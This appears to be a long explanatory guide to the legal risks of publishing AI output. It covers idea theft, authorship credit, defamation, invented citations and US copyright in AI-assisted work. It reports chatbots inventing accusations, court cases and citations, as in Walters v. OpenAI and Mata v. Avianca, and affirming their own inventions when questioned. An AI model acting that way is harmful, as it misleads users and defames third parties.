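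People can make binding contracts about ideas. In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), Victor Desny had phoned the film director Billy Wilder's office with a story about a man trapped in a cave. Desny said that he had asked to be paid if Wilder used the story, and that Wilder's secretary had agreed. Paramount later released *Ace in the Hole*, Wilder's film on the same subject. The events were real and anybody could have filmed them, but the California Supreme Court still let Desny's claim go to trial. It held that a court can infer a promise to pay if the recipient chose to hear the idea knowing that it came at a price. Someone who blurts out an idea before making a bargain has no such claim.

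The professor made no bargain with the consultant, so this rule doesn't apply. It could apply to a film producer who accepts a writer's pitch on those terms, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a fresh version. Rewording the pitch would be no defence, because the producer promised to pay for the idea. A producer who heard the pitch and later got a similar plot from a chatbot without mentioning the pitch would have a better defence, and the saved prompts would be useful evidence.

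Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. The professor published the method in a book, so it isn't secret. But suppose an employee of a rival firm had pasted the firm's confidential method into a chatbot, and a model trained on that conversation had suggested the method to the consultant. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, she would be liable for using it only if she knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained or passed on the secret wrongfully, or that she had received it by mistake. An ordinary chatbot answer would give her no reason to know that. An answer marked "internal use only" might, and a letter from the rival's lawyers would, so she could not claim ignorance if she kept using the method after receiving one.

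Patent law is harsher on the innocent, since a patent owner can sue somebody who had never heard of the patent.

### Research misconduct

The US government's policy on research misconduct defines plagiarism as appropriating "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit". A researcher who uses someone else's method without credit can therefore commit plagiarism even after rewriting every sentence. The policy covers federally funded research, so it would apply to a university scientist who put the professor's method into a grant application, but not to the consultant's trade-magazine essay. The penalties include a ban on federal funding.

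Using an uncredited idea is misconduct only if the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A scientist who had never heard of the professor didn't act intentionally or knowingly, so the remaining question is whether they were reckless. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees health research, defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. Researchers have known since at least 2025 that models can present other people's methods as new. A scientist who submits a model's proposal without searching the literature is therefore in a weak position, while one who searched properly and missed the source has a good defence.

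Universities can set stricter rules of their own. A journal can also correct or retract a paper without finding anyone at fault.

### Why journals don't accept a model as an author

Under the federal definition, a researcher can't plagiarise a model, because a model isn't "another person". Journals nevertheless want to know what it did.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says an author must contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A model could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it can't be held accountable for errors in the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that an AI tool isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

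Both bodies instead ask the human authors to disclose which tool they used and how, and hold them responsible for everything in the paper. The ICMJE also expects authors to be able to assert that the AI-produced parts contain no plagiarism, which few can be sure of given how badly the detectors did.

Computer scientists disagree about how much authors should disclose. According to SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of a computing education conference, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) no longer tries to make authors disclose every use of a language model and instead sets expectations for responsible use. Feige (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, would require authors to report the extent of AI's role but would let them choose their tools. Disclosure rules also depend on authors being honest. NeurIPS (2026), an AI conference, found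 so many apparent breaches of its rules among its position papers that it called relying on authors' declarations "insufficient" and began auditing where such papers came from.

### The spanning tree paper

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where the weight of a link might be the length of cable between two towns. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one in linear time (time proportional to the size of the network) without random choices. The best earlier method that avoided random choices was slower than linear by a factor that grows very slowly and stays below five for any network a computer could store. On November 23, 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) gave a linear-time method without random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

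Researchers quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas of their work "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify the work carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Such statements are no longer unusual. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions four researchers who likewise credit a model with the main ideas of a result about measuring quantum states.

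Other authors divide the work differently. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, claims the main idea and framework, and credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the human author reports asking ChatGPT whether the failure of the Jacobian conjecture might mean a related conjecture was also false. ChatGPT produced a counterexample without further help, and Claude then found a smaller one. The author accepts full responsibility for every claim in the paper. Readers can tell from either statement whose idea it was, which they couldn't if it said only that "AI tools assisted with this work".

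There is no settled way to cite a model's work. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) lists the 37-page comparison of the Jacobian papers by title, with no author. It labels the comparison an "AI-produced note" and names the people who sent and received it.

### What STOC asks of authors

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has rewritten its rules for 2027 with such papers in mind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions.

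STOC requires every listed author to be human and holds the authors fully responsible for the paper. They must disclose substantive AI use, but not minor copy-editing. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. Despite the cap, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences and the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers expected.

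Authors must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but a listed author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. An author who doesn't understand a proof can easily write a vague disclosure but would struggle to explain the proof for half an hour. However, an author who does understand it may still give a poor talk.

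Khanna and colleagues posted their paper three weeks after STOC's deadline, so they presumably did not submit it there. Their statement is at least as frank as the rules require.

### Is checking and explaining enough?

The objection to their authorship is that a referee who checks a proof doesn't become its author, and neither does an editor who makes it clearer. If a human colleague had supplied all the main ideas, leaving that colleague off the paper would have been a serious breach of research ethics. Hiring committees also read author lists as evidence of who can solve hard problems, and a list of three people is weak evidence of that if a model solved the problem.

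The comparison with a colleague isn't quite right, because an omitted colleague loses recognition and perhaps a job, while a model has no career to damage. Someone also has to answer for the result, and only the three authors can.

Checking and explaining a proof can be hard work too. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. A computer had checked the proof, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Aaronson (2026) later posted the abstract of a talk that offered other researchers a "mental map of the proof". Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks whether the field exists to create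 knowledge, to spread it, to train students or to solve society's problems. People who explain a proof deserve more credit the more the field exists to spread knowledge and train students.

The case for authorship seems stronger, provided that the authors have really checked the work and state what the model did as plainly as Khanna and colleagues do. The worry about hiring committees remains, because citations don't include these disclosures. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, cites the spanning tree result under the three human names, as it would any other paper, so a reader who sees only the citation won't learn that the main ideas came from a model.

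Crediting the model also doesn't establish that an idea is new. No one had published a linear-time method for spanning trees without random choices, so the model can't have copied a complete solution, but it could have reused an idea from a paper the human authors didn't know. The consultant has less reason to think her chatbot's method is new, since managers have been writing about late projects for decades. If she searches and finds nothing, she can honestly write that a chatbot suggested the method and that she doesn't know who devised it. If she finds the professor's book, she should name the professor, because crediting only the chatbot, though accurate, would leave out the person who had the idea.

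## Checking the facts before putting your name to them

The consultant's essay still accuses a named executive of a fraud that never happened. A plagiarism checker would not flag the accusation, because nobody had written it before. The model produced those words because they were likely, and an accusation of fraud can be likely in a paragraph about a failed project and the person in charge, even when it is false. Users often miss such errors. Sadeddine and colleagues cite research in which people relied heavily on a model's answers, and warn that people may do so even when the answers are false.

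Models invent court cases, books and figures in the same way. A false accusation can lead to a defamation suit, while an invented source more often costs the person who used it a fine or a fee. Wrong advice sometimes has no legal consequences, even if a reader is badly hurt by following it.

### What the executive would have to prove

Defamation law differs between US states. In general, the executive would have to prove that the consultant published a false statement of fact about the executive, that the statement would damage a person's reputation, that the consultant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. "The executive ran the project badly" is usually an opinion, while "the executive faked the invoices" is a factual claim that a court can test. Leaving out the executive's name helps only if readers can't work out who the consultant means.

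"Publication" has a wider meaning in defamation law than in everyday speech. The law professor Volokh points out in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that defamation law has always applied to messages between two people, such as personal letters. If the consultant sent the essay to her client before the magazine printed it, she had already published the accusation.

The degree of fault an executive must prove depends on how prominent the executive is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official can win only by proving "actual malice". This means that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. The Court later extended the rule to public figures and explained that a writer is reckless if they publish a statement despite serious doubts about it. Most states let a private person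 win by proving negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

If the consultant honestly believed the accusation, she would probably win against a famous executive, because she did not ignore any doubts about it. She would probably lose against a little-known manager, because OpenAI's terms told her to check the output and a ten-minute web search would have turned up no sign of a fraud. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* explains that, on a matter of public concern, a private person who proves only negligence must also show actual losses, such as lost income.

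One wrong fact can be very expensive, as two recent cases show, though neither involved AI. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million against the *New York Times* for incorrectly reporting that a college basketball player was at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). Ordinary people lose such cases too. In 2025 an appeals court upheld a $75,000 verdict in a dispute between neighbours, one of whom had posted false information on Facebook about the other's past plea agreement, according to Day on Torts, a Tennessee law blog.

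### Why repeating a falsehood counts

US courts generally treat a person who repeats a libel as if she had made the accusation herself, since the repetition reaches new readers, so the consultant can't easily defend herself by saying that she only repeated what the chatbot told her. Naming the chatbot doesn't help much, because "according to ChatGPT, the executive faked the invoices" still conveys the accusation to readers.

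Defamation law has an exception for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, which lets journalists cover a lawsuit without having to prove its allegations. The exception doesn't cover inaccurate reports, including reports of lawsuits that were never filed.

A lawyer quoted in The Daily Record (2025) says that a journalist or businessperson who lightly edits AI output, or mixes it with their own words, is clearly a publisher. The lawyer is less sure about fully automated publishing. The consultant changed a few words and signed the essay, so by the lawyer's reasoning she is clearly a publisher.

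Even so, there seems to be no ruling from 2025 or 2026 that holds a person liable in defamation for publishing a falsehood written by a model. The best-known suits target AI companies instead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth US claims over AI output in June 2026. A court case involving a University of Tennessee coach may test how far a human is to blame for AI-generated content, according to Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*

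The lack of rulings shouldn't reassure the consultant much. Someone can sue a magazine over a false sentence without knowing that a model wrote it, so some of these cases may look like ordinary libel suits. Others probably end with a correction or a settlement.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a nationally known radio host and gun-rights advocate, was the first person to sue an AI developer over an invented accusation. The accusation arose in May 2023, while Frederick Riehl, editor-in-chief of AmmoLand.com, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation against Washington state's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes the conversation step by step.

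Riehl first pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. After he tried the same link twice more, ChatGPT produced a summary saying that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

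According to Walters's court filing, which Volokh quotes, Riehl asked ChatGPT for the full text and got a fake complaint with the wrong case number. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation had sued. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already found the story suspicious. The ABA Journal reports that he established within about an hour and a half that it was false and never published it.

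Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Goldman quotes her three separate reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it, given OpenAI's repeated warnings and ChatGPT's statements about what it couldn't read.

She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that releasing a program known to invent things was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this would make AI companies liable for every error, however careful they were. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Because he was a public figure, he also needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the answer was probably false, and he had none. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

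The reasoning about warnings is open to doubt. English (2025) writes that American law has long allowed claims over damaging assertions even when readers can see that they might be false. A newspaper that printed rumours about its neighbours could hardly avoid liability by adding a notice that some may be wrong. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to draw many lessons from, and notes that if warnings were always enough, such suits would be over.

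Defamation suits over AI output are continuing. In July 2026, Google failed to get one by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A German court has gone further and held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, though Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

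### If the journalist had published it

OpenAI's defence would have been little use to Riehl if he had published the claim. AmmoLand's readers had not seen the warnings or the failed attempts to open the link. They would have read a plain statement from an editor that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement, and many of them might have known who Walters was. Walters would also have found it easier to prove harm if a whole readership had seen the claim, rather than one sceptical journalist.

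Walters would still have had to prove actual malice, but Riehl's own suspicions would have been good evidence of it. The facts that helped OpenAI, such as the warnings and Riehl's experience of ChatGPT making things up, would have counted against him.

AEI also expects a plaintiff to do better against a newspaper than against an AI company, and argues that journalists who rely on such output would be acting negligently and recklessly. The claim of recklessness goes too far, because a journalist who trusts ChatGPT without any doubts is careless but not reckless under the Supreme Court's definition. Walters would lose against that journalist, though a private person might win. As more people learn that models invent things, juries may find it harder to believe that a journalist had no doubts.

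### The stricter rule in England

In England and Wales, a defamation claimant doesn't have to prove fault or falsity. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, intention is immaterial, so a publisher has no defence in failing to realise that AI-generated content was untrue. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) leaves it to the defendant to show that the accusation is "substantially true".

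Blaming the chatbot doesn't work as a defence in English defamation law. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* describe a long-standing rule that defendants can't escape liability by proving they only repeated what someone else said, and Flascher (2023) applies the same reasoning to text from a model.

The consultant's best defence would be section 4 of the Act, which protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Flascher thinks this defence could protect some users, depending partly on what they did to verify the statement first. The consultant did nothing to verify hers, so she would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable.

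English law is harder on claimants in that they must show the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026) doubts that Walters could have shown this, since the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it, but expects harder cases where people republish AI-generated claims more widely.

England's stricter libel rules pose little risk to an American writing for an American magazine. An English court can hear a libel claim against someone who lives outside the United Kingdom only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it. Since 2010, US courts have also refused to enforce foreign libel judgments that don't meet American free-speech standards, unless the defendant would also have lost under American law. The English rules matter more for writers with an English publisher or readership.

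### Does Section 230 protect someone who pastes output?

Section 230, a 1996 US law, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what other people post on them. It also bars courts from treating the "user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The consultant could argue that OpenAI provided the sentence about the executive and that she only passed it on.

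She would have some support. Volokh notes in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that courts have protected people who copied text they found online into their own posts. In one of the cases he cites, *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had reposted someone else's article in online discussion groups.

Volokh mainly argues that AI companies are not immune, because their programs compose new accusations instead of passing on old ones. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, has also said that it will be no defence when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Neither was talking about users, but the reasoning helps them, because if OpenAI created the accusation, somebody other than the consultant provided it.

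EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that Section 230 also protects an AI company whose product merely aggregates existing information, as a search engine does, even if that information is defamatory. A user who reposts such a summary could make the same argument. It wouldn't help with the fraud allegation against the executive, because that allegation wasn't on the web.

There are also good reasons why the defence might fail. The law treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information as its provider. The consultant chose the topic, wrote the prompt, edited the answer and signed it. If she had asked the chatbot which executive's dishonesty made the project fail, she would have helped to create the accusation. A court could also see the model as her tool, as the court in the Quizlet case did, and then nobody else could be the provider.

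Another problem is that the copy-and-paste cases involve text that its author meant for the internet. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable person would have thought the writer had supplied the text for publication online. An answer in a private chat may not meet that test, although a user who asked for a blog post would have a better argument. Publishing the text in a printed magazine is even further from what Congress was trying to protect.

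Judges may also dislike leaving the victim with nobody to hold liable. Volokh points out that Section 230 normally still lets the victim sue the original author. But if the user is immune and the provider wins, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, the executive has no remedy against either. Whether Section 230 protects the user seems to be undecided. Someone who pastes unedited output into an online post, clearly marked as a chatbot's answer, has a respectable argument for immunity. The consultant's argument is poor because she edited the essay and published it in print as her own.

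### What invented sources have cost

Courts have punished people for invented sources far more often than for invented accusations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

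The case is now one of many in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which covers court decisions about invented material, usually false citations. The database held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate British count, reached 100 that month, including suspected cases.

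Courts are finding more false citations, but these figures don't measure how often lawyers' AI use goes wrong. Nobody counts the filings in which someone caught the error before the court did, and judges now know to look for false citations.

Penalties have risen above the $5,000 in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The lawyer had relied on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings.

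A judge can punish lawyers this way because they answer to the court for what they file. The consultant doesn't, but her client can ask for the money back, as happened to Deloitte's Australian firm in 2025. It had written a report for the Australian government, at a cost of about A$440,000, on the system of penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, even though the government department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

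Two years earlier, a group of Australian academics had sent a Senate inquiry a submission criticising the big consulting firms, including Deloitte. One of the academics had used Google's Bard chatbot for research, and it produced false accusations, including that KPMG was involved in the underpayment of workers at 7-Eleven shops. The submission also wrongly linked Deloitte to the collapse of Probuild, a building company that Deloitte had never audited. The academics apologised. Parliamentary privilege protected the submission from a defamation suit, but would not have protected a newspaper article with the same claims.

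A source can be real and still not support the text. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left in the false statements of law they contained. The Delaware court issued an opinion on sanctions in November 2026. A user who fixes only the formatting of a bad citation makes the same mistake.

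### When wrong advice is negligent

A false statement about mushrooms can kill a reader, even though it defames nobody. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies of the book from its British publisher and sold them in the United States.

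The federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that the strict rules on defective products cover the physical book, not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no general duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing. They accepted that aeronautical charts are different because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one.

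*Winter* offers less protection to someone who sells a mushroom guide written by a chatbot than it gave Putnam. Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, so the court did not have to decide what the encyclopedia's authors owed readers. American courts have usually been reluctant to let the public sue over bad advice in books, but a self-publisher who printed a model's identification tips without checking them would be a less sympathetic defendant than Putnam. If the seller had promised that an expert had checked the text, the seller would also be liable for that promise.

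A different rule applies to reports written for a particular client. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can owe compensation for the financial loss it causes. Only a limited group can claim, mainly the people the writer meant to guide, and they must have been justified in relying on the information. Lawyers call this negligent misrepresentation, or negligent misstatement in England.

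Suppose the consultant's report for her client includes an invented statistic that a two-week buffer prevents 90% of delays. Relying on that buffer, the client signs a contract with heavy penalties for lateness and loses $200,000. The client has a plausible claim in states that follow this rule, and perhaps one for breach of contract too. A stranger who read the same figure in the trade magazine and relied on it in the same way almost certainly has no claim, because the consultant was not advising that reader. If the client knew that the figure came straight from a chatbot, the consultant could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on it when signing a contract.

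### Matching the check to the mistake

A draft is better checked by marking every checkable statement and starting with those that could do the most damage if wrong. Reading from top to bottom for anything odd works poorly, because invented facts are usually written in the same confident tone as true ones.

| What the draft contains | What to do before publishing | A mistake this would have caught |
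|---|---|---|
| An accusation against a person or firm | Find the court filing, ruling or official record independently; delete the accusation if there isn't one | The Australian academics' scandals |
| A summary of a real document | Read the document and check that an allegation hasn't become a finding | The overstated summaries alleged in the two suits of June 2026 |
| A case, book or article | Find it in a court database or library catalogue, then open it | *Mata*; Deloitte's references |
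| A claim with a real source behind it | Read the passage and ask whether it supports the claim | The Delaware brief |
| A number that a client may act on | Trace it to the original data and redo the calculation | The consultant's 90% |
| Instructions that could injure someone | Have a qualified person check every step | The mushroom advice in *Winter* |

If the output accuses someone of wrongdoing, the user should also check that it has the right person. The Volokh Conspiracy mentions *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit over output that merged material about two people with similar names. A real conviction is no defence if it belongs to somebody else, so the user should match the person's employer, age or home town as well as the name.

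None of these checks should rely on asking the chatbot whether its output is true. *Mata* and *Walters* both show that a model may confirm its own invention. Chatbots that search for sources are more reliable, but not enough to replace reading the sources. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but even a much lower rate would leave errors in a long report.

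The user should keep a note of what she checked and where. If she still publishes a false statement, the note is evidence of reasonable care, which matters to a negligence claim in the United States and to the public interest defence in England. She should also correct the text quickly if someone complains, since many US states limit damages after a prompt correction. If the executive sends the consultant proof that there was no fraud and she then sells the essay to a second client, she can no longer say she believed the accusation.

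## How much human work makes a person the author in the United States

In the United States, copyright covers only what a person originated in a text, and courts don't set a minimum share of human work for the text as a whole. The consultant's complaint against the competitor that copied her essay therefore depends on which parts of it count as her own writing, even if she has removed the journalist's paragraph and the false accusation and credited the professor.

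### From the camera to the Creativity Machine

The rule comes from a dispute about photography. In 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies of it without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court disagreed, defining an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin." It held that Sarony was the portrait's author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression on Wilde's face.

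In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the opposite case, in which a machine does everything, by applying to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his software, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's author and himself only as its owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

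In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, looked at how Congress used the word elsewhere in it. A copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, a widow, widower or child can inherit some of the author's rights. Joint authors must intend to combine their work, and an owner who transfers a copyright must sign the transfer. Software has no lifespan, family, intentions or signature, and the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them.

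The court based its conclusion on the Act as a whole and on the Copyright Office's practice before Congress passed the Act in 1976. No single provision decided the case, since a person without children, for example, can still be an author. Millett also noted that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books even when the law barred them from owning the copyrights.

Thaler argued that companies can be authors, because an employer gets the copyright in what its employees write. The court answered that the Act only says an employer is "considered the author". The rights pass to the employer from a human being who created the work, and here there was no such person.

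The court also relied on a commission that Congress had set up in the 1970s to study computers and copyright. The commission compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter, which does only what a person directs it to do. Users of language models could cite this comparison to argue that they are the authors, because the computer contributes no authorship. But the commission was describing machines that did not determine the wording, whereas a language model determines nearly every word of an essay.

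### What the Supreme Court left open

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The Court turns down most cases brought to it, and a refusal doesn't mean it agrees with the appeals court's ruling. That ruling binds the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., but judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

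The appeals court left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, because it found the requirement in the Copyright Act. If the Constitution doesn't require it, Congress could extend copyright to machine-made works by amending the Act.

The more important question for a user is whether she can be the author of text a model wrote for her. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court would not consider this argument since he had not made it to the Copyright Office. The court called disagreements over how much AI may contribute "neither here nor there" in his case.

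The ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* says that the author can be the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's commentary of the same name concludes that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because applicants can name the user instead of the machine. That seems too optimistic. The consultant can put her own name on an application, but she still has to show that she originated something in the essay, and the Copyright Office doesn't think a prompt is enough.

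### Why the Copyright Office treats prompts as instructions

The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, compares a person who prompts a model to a client who commissions a work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a client's representative told programmers what tasks some software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she wasn't an author, because she had only described the program that the programmers wrote.

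A person can sometimes be the author of work that someone else carries out. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in specific detail to combine them. The printer brought the maps to a common scale and relettered the street names. The court accepted that the man could be the author because the printer had not changed the substance of what he had expressed. By the same reasoning, a novelist who dictates a book to a typist is its author.

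In the Copyright Office's view, writing a prompt is like what the customer did in *S.O.S. v. Payday*, who told a programmer what its software should do and was not an author of the result. To illustrate, the Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt several lines long for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper in stormy weather. The image matched only some of the prompt. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt had left out, including the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

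According to the Copyright Office, revising a prompt doesn't make someone the author of the output, because the result of each new attempt is still left to chance. Picking the best result doesn't either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, where finding one doesn't make the visitor its painter.

Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, also law professors, disagreed in their comments to the Office. They argued that a person who gives a model enough detail for the output to reflect her own conception should count as its author. The Office accepted that prompts might one day give users enough control, but found that they didn't yet. Its report doesn't bind the courts, and courts in some other countries, notably China, have been more willing to treat people who write prompts as authors.

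### What a user can own

The Copyright Office accepts that people can own parts of AI-assisted work, most clearly when their own material remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from it and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves. Copyright did not cover the realistic lighting and shading.

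Writers do the same thing when they paste a draft into a chatbot. The report mentions a user who uploads a first-person story and asks for it in the third person. Most of the user's sentences would remain, with different pronouns, and the user would keep the copyright in them.

A person can also own a creative selection or arrangement of material that she doesn't own. Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with images from Midjourney, an AI image generator. The Office decided that copyright covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not the individual images. If the consultant asked a model for fifty short anecdotes about late projects, chose twelve and put them in an order that built an argument, she could make a similar claim. A competitor could reprint one anecdote, but not the whole sequence. The Office generally won't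 register a selection of only two or three items, so choosing one essay out of three doesn't qualify.

Later editing can also count as authorship if the changes meet the low standard of creativity set in *Feist*. But the copyright covers only the changes, so a person who rewrites one paragraph of a model's essay gets copyright in only that paragraph.

None of this affects someone who uses a model for ideas and then writes the text herself. The Office says that asking a model for a preliminary outline, without copying it into the finished work, should not affect the author's copyright.

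### The Allen case

Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he generated in 2022 with the AI model Midjourney. It won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. His application to register it that September didn't mention AI, but the prize had made the news, and the Copyright Office asked how he had made the image.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Jason Allen told the Office about how he made his image. He said he had entered prompts "at least 624 times", and Midjourney had produced four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations and picked his favourite, which he then retouched in Photoshop and enlarged. He said the prompts covered things like scene, tone, colours and composition, but he refused to disclose their wording because doing so could be like explaining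 a magic trick.

The Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own edits if he added an exclusion, a statement leaving the AI-generated material out of the claim. Allen declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused his application, then denied both of his requests to reconsider. He sued in Colorado in September 2024.

On August 25, 2025, Allen asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, and Professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him nine days later, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, reports that Allen compared his use of Midjourney to using a camera. The government answered in January 2026 and asked for judgment in its favour. The case was still undecided in July 2026, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

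### Effort and chance

Allen's 624 prompts, probably the best-known fact in the case, are weak evidence of authorship. *Feist* rejected the idea that hard work earns a copyright. The Copyright Office compares Allen to a collector who sends a painter back to the easel several times before accepting the portrait. The painter is still the author, even though the collector may have worked hard. The Office adds that a person who needs hundreds of attempts to get an acceptable picture can't have had much control over any of them.

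Counting prompts would also be impractical. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular stick-like cartoon character that somebody made with seven prompts. If effort decided such cases, a judge would have to decide how many prompts, between 7 and 624, make someone an author, and the Copyright Act gives no basis for choosing a number.

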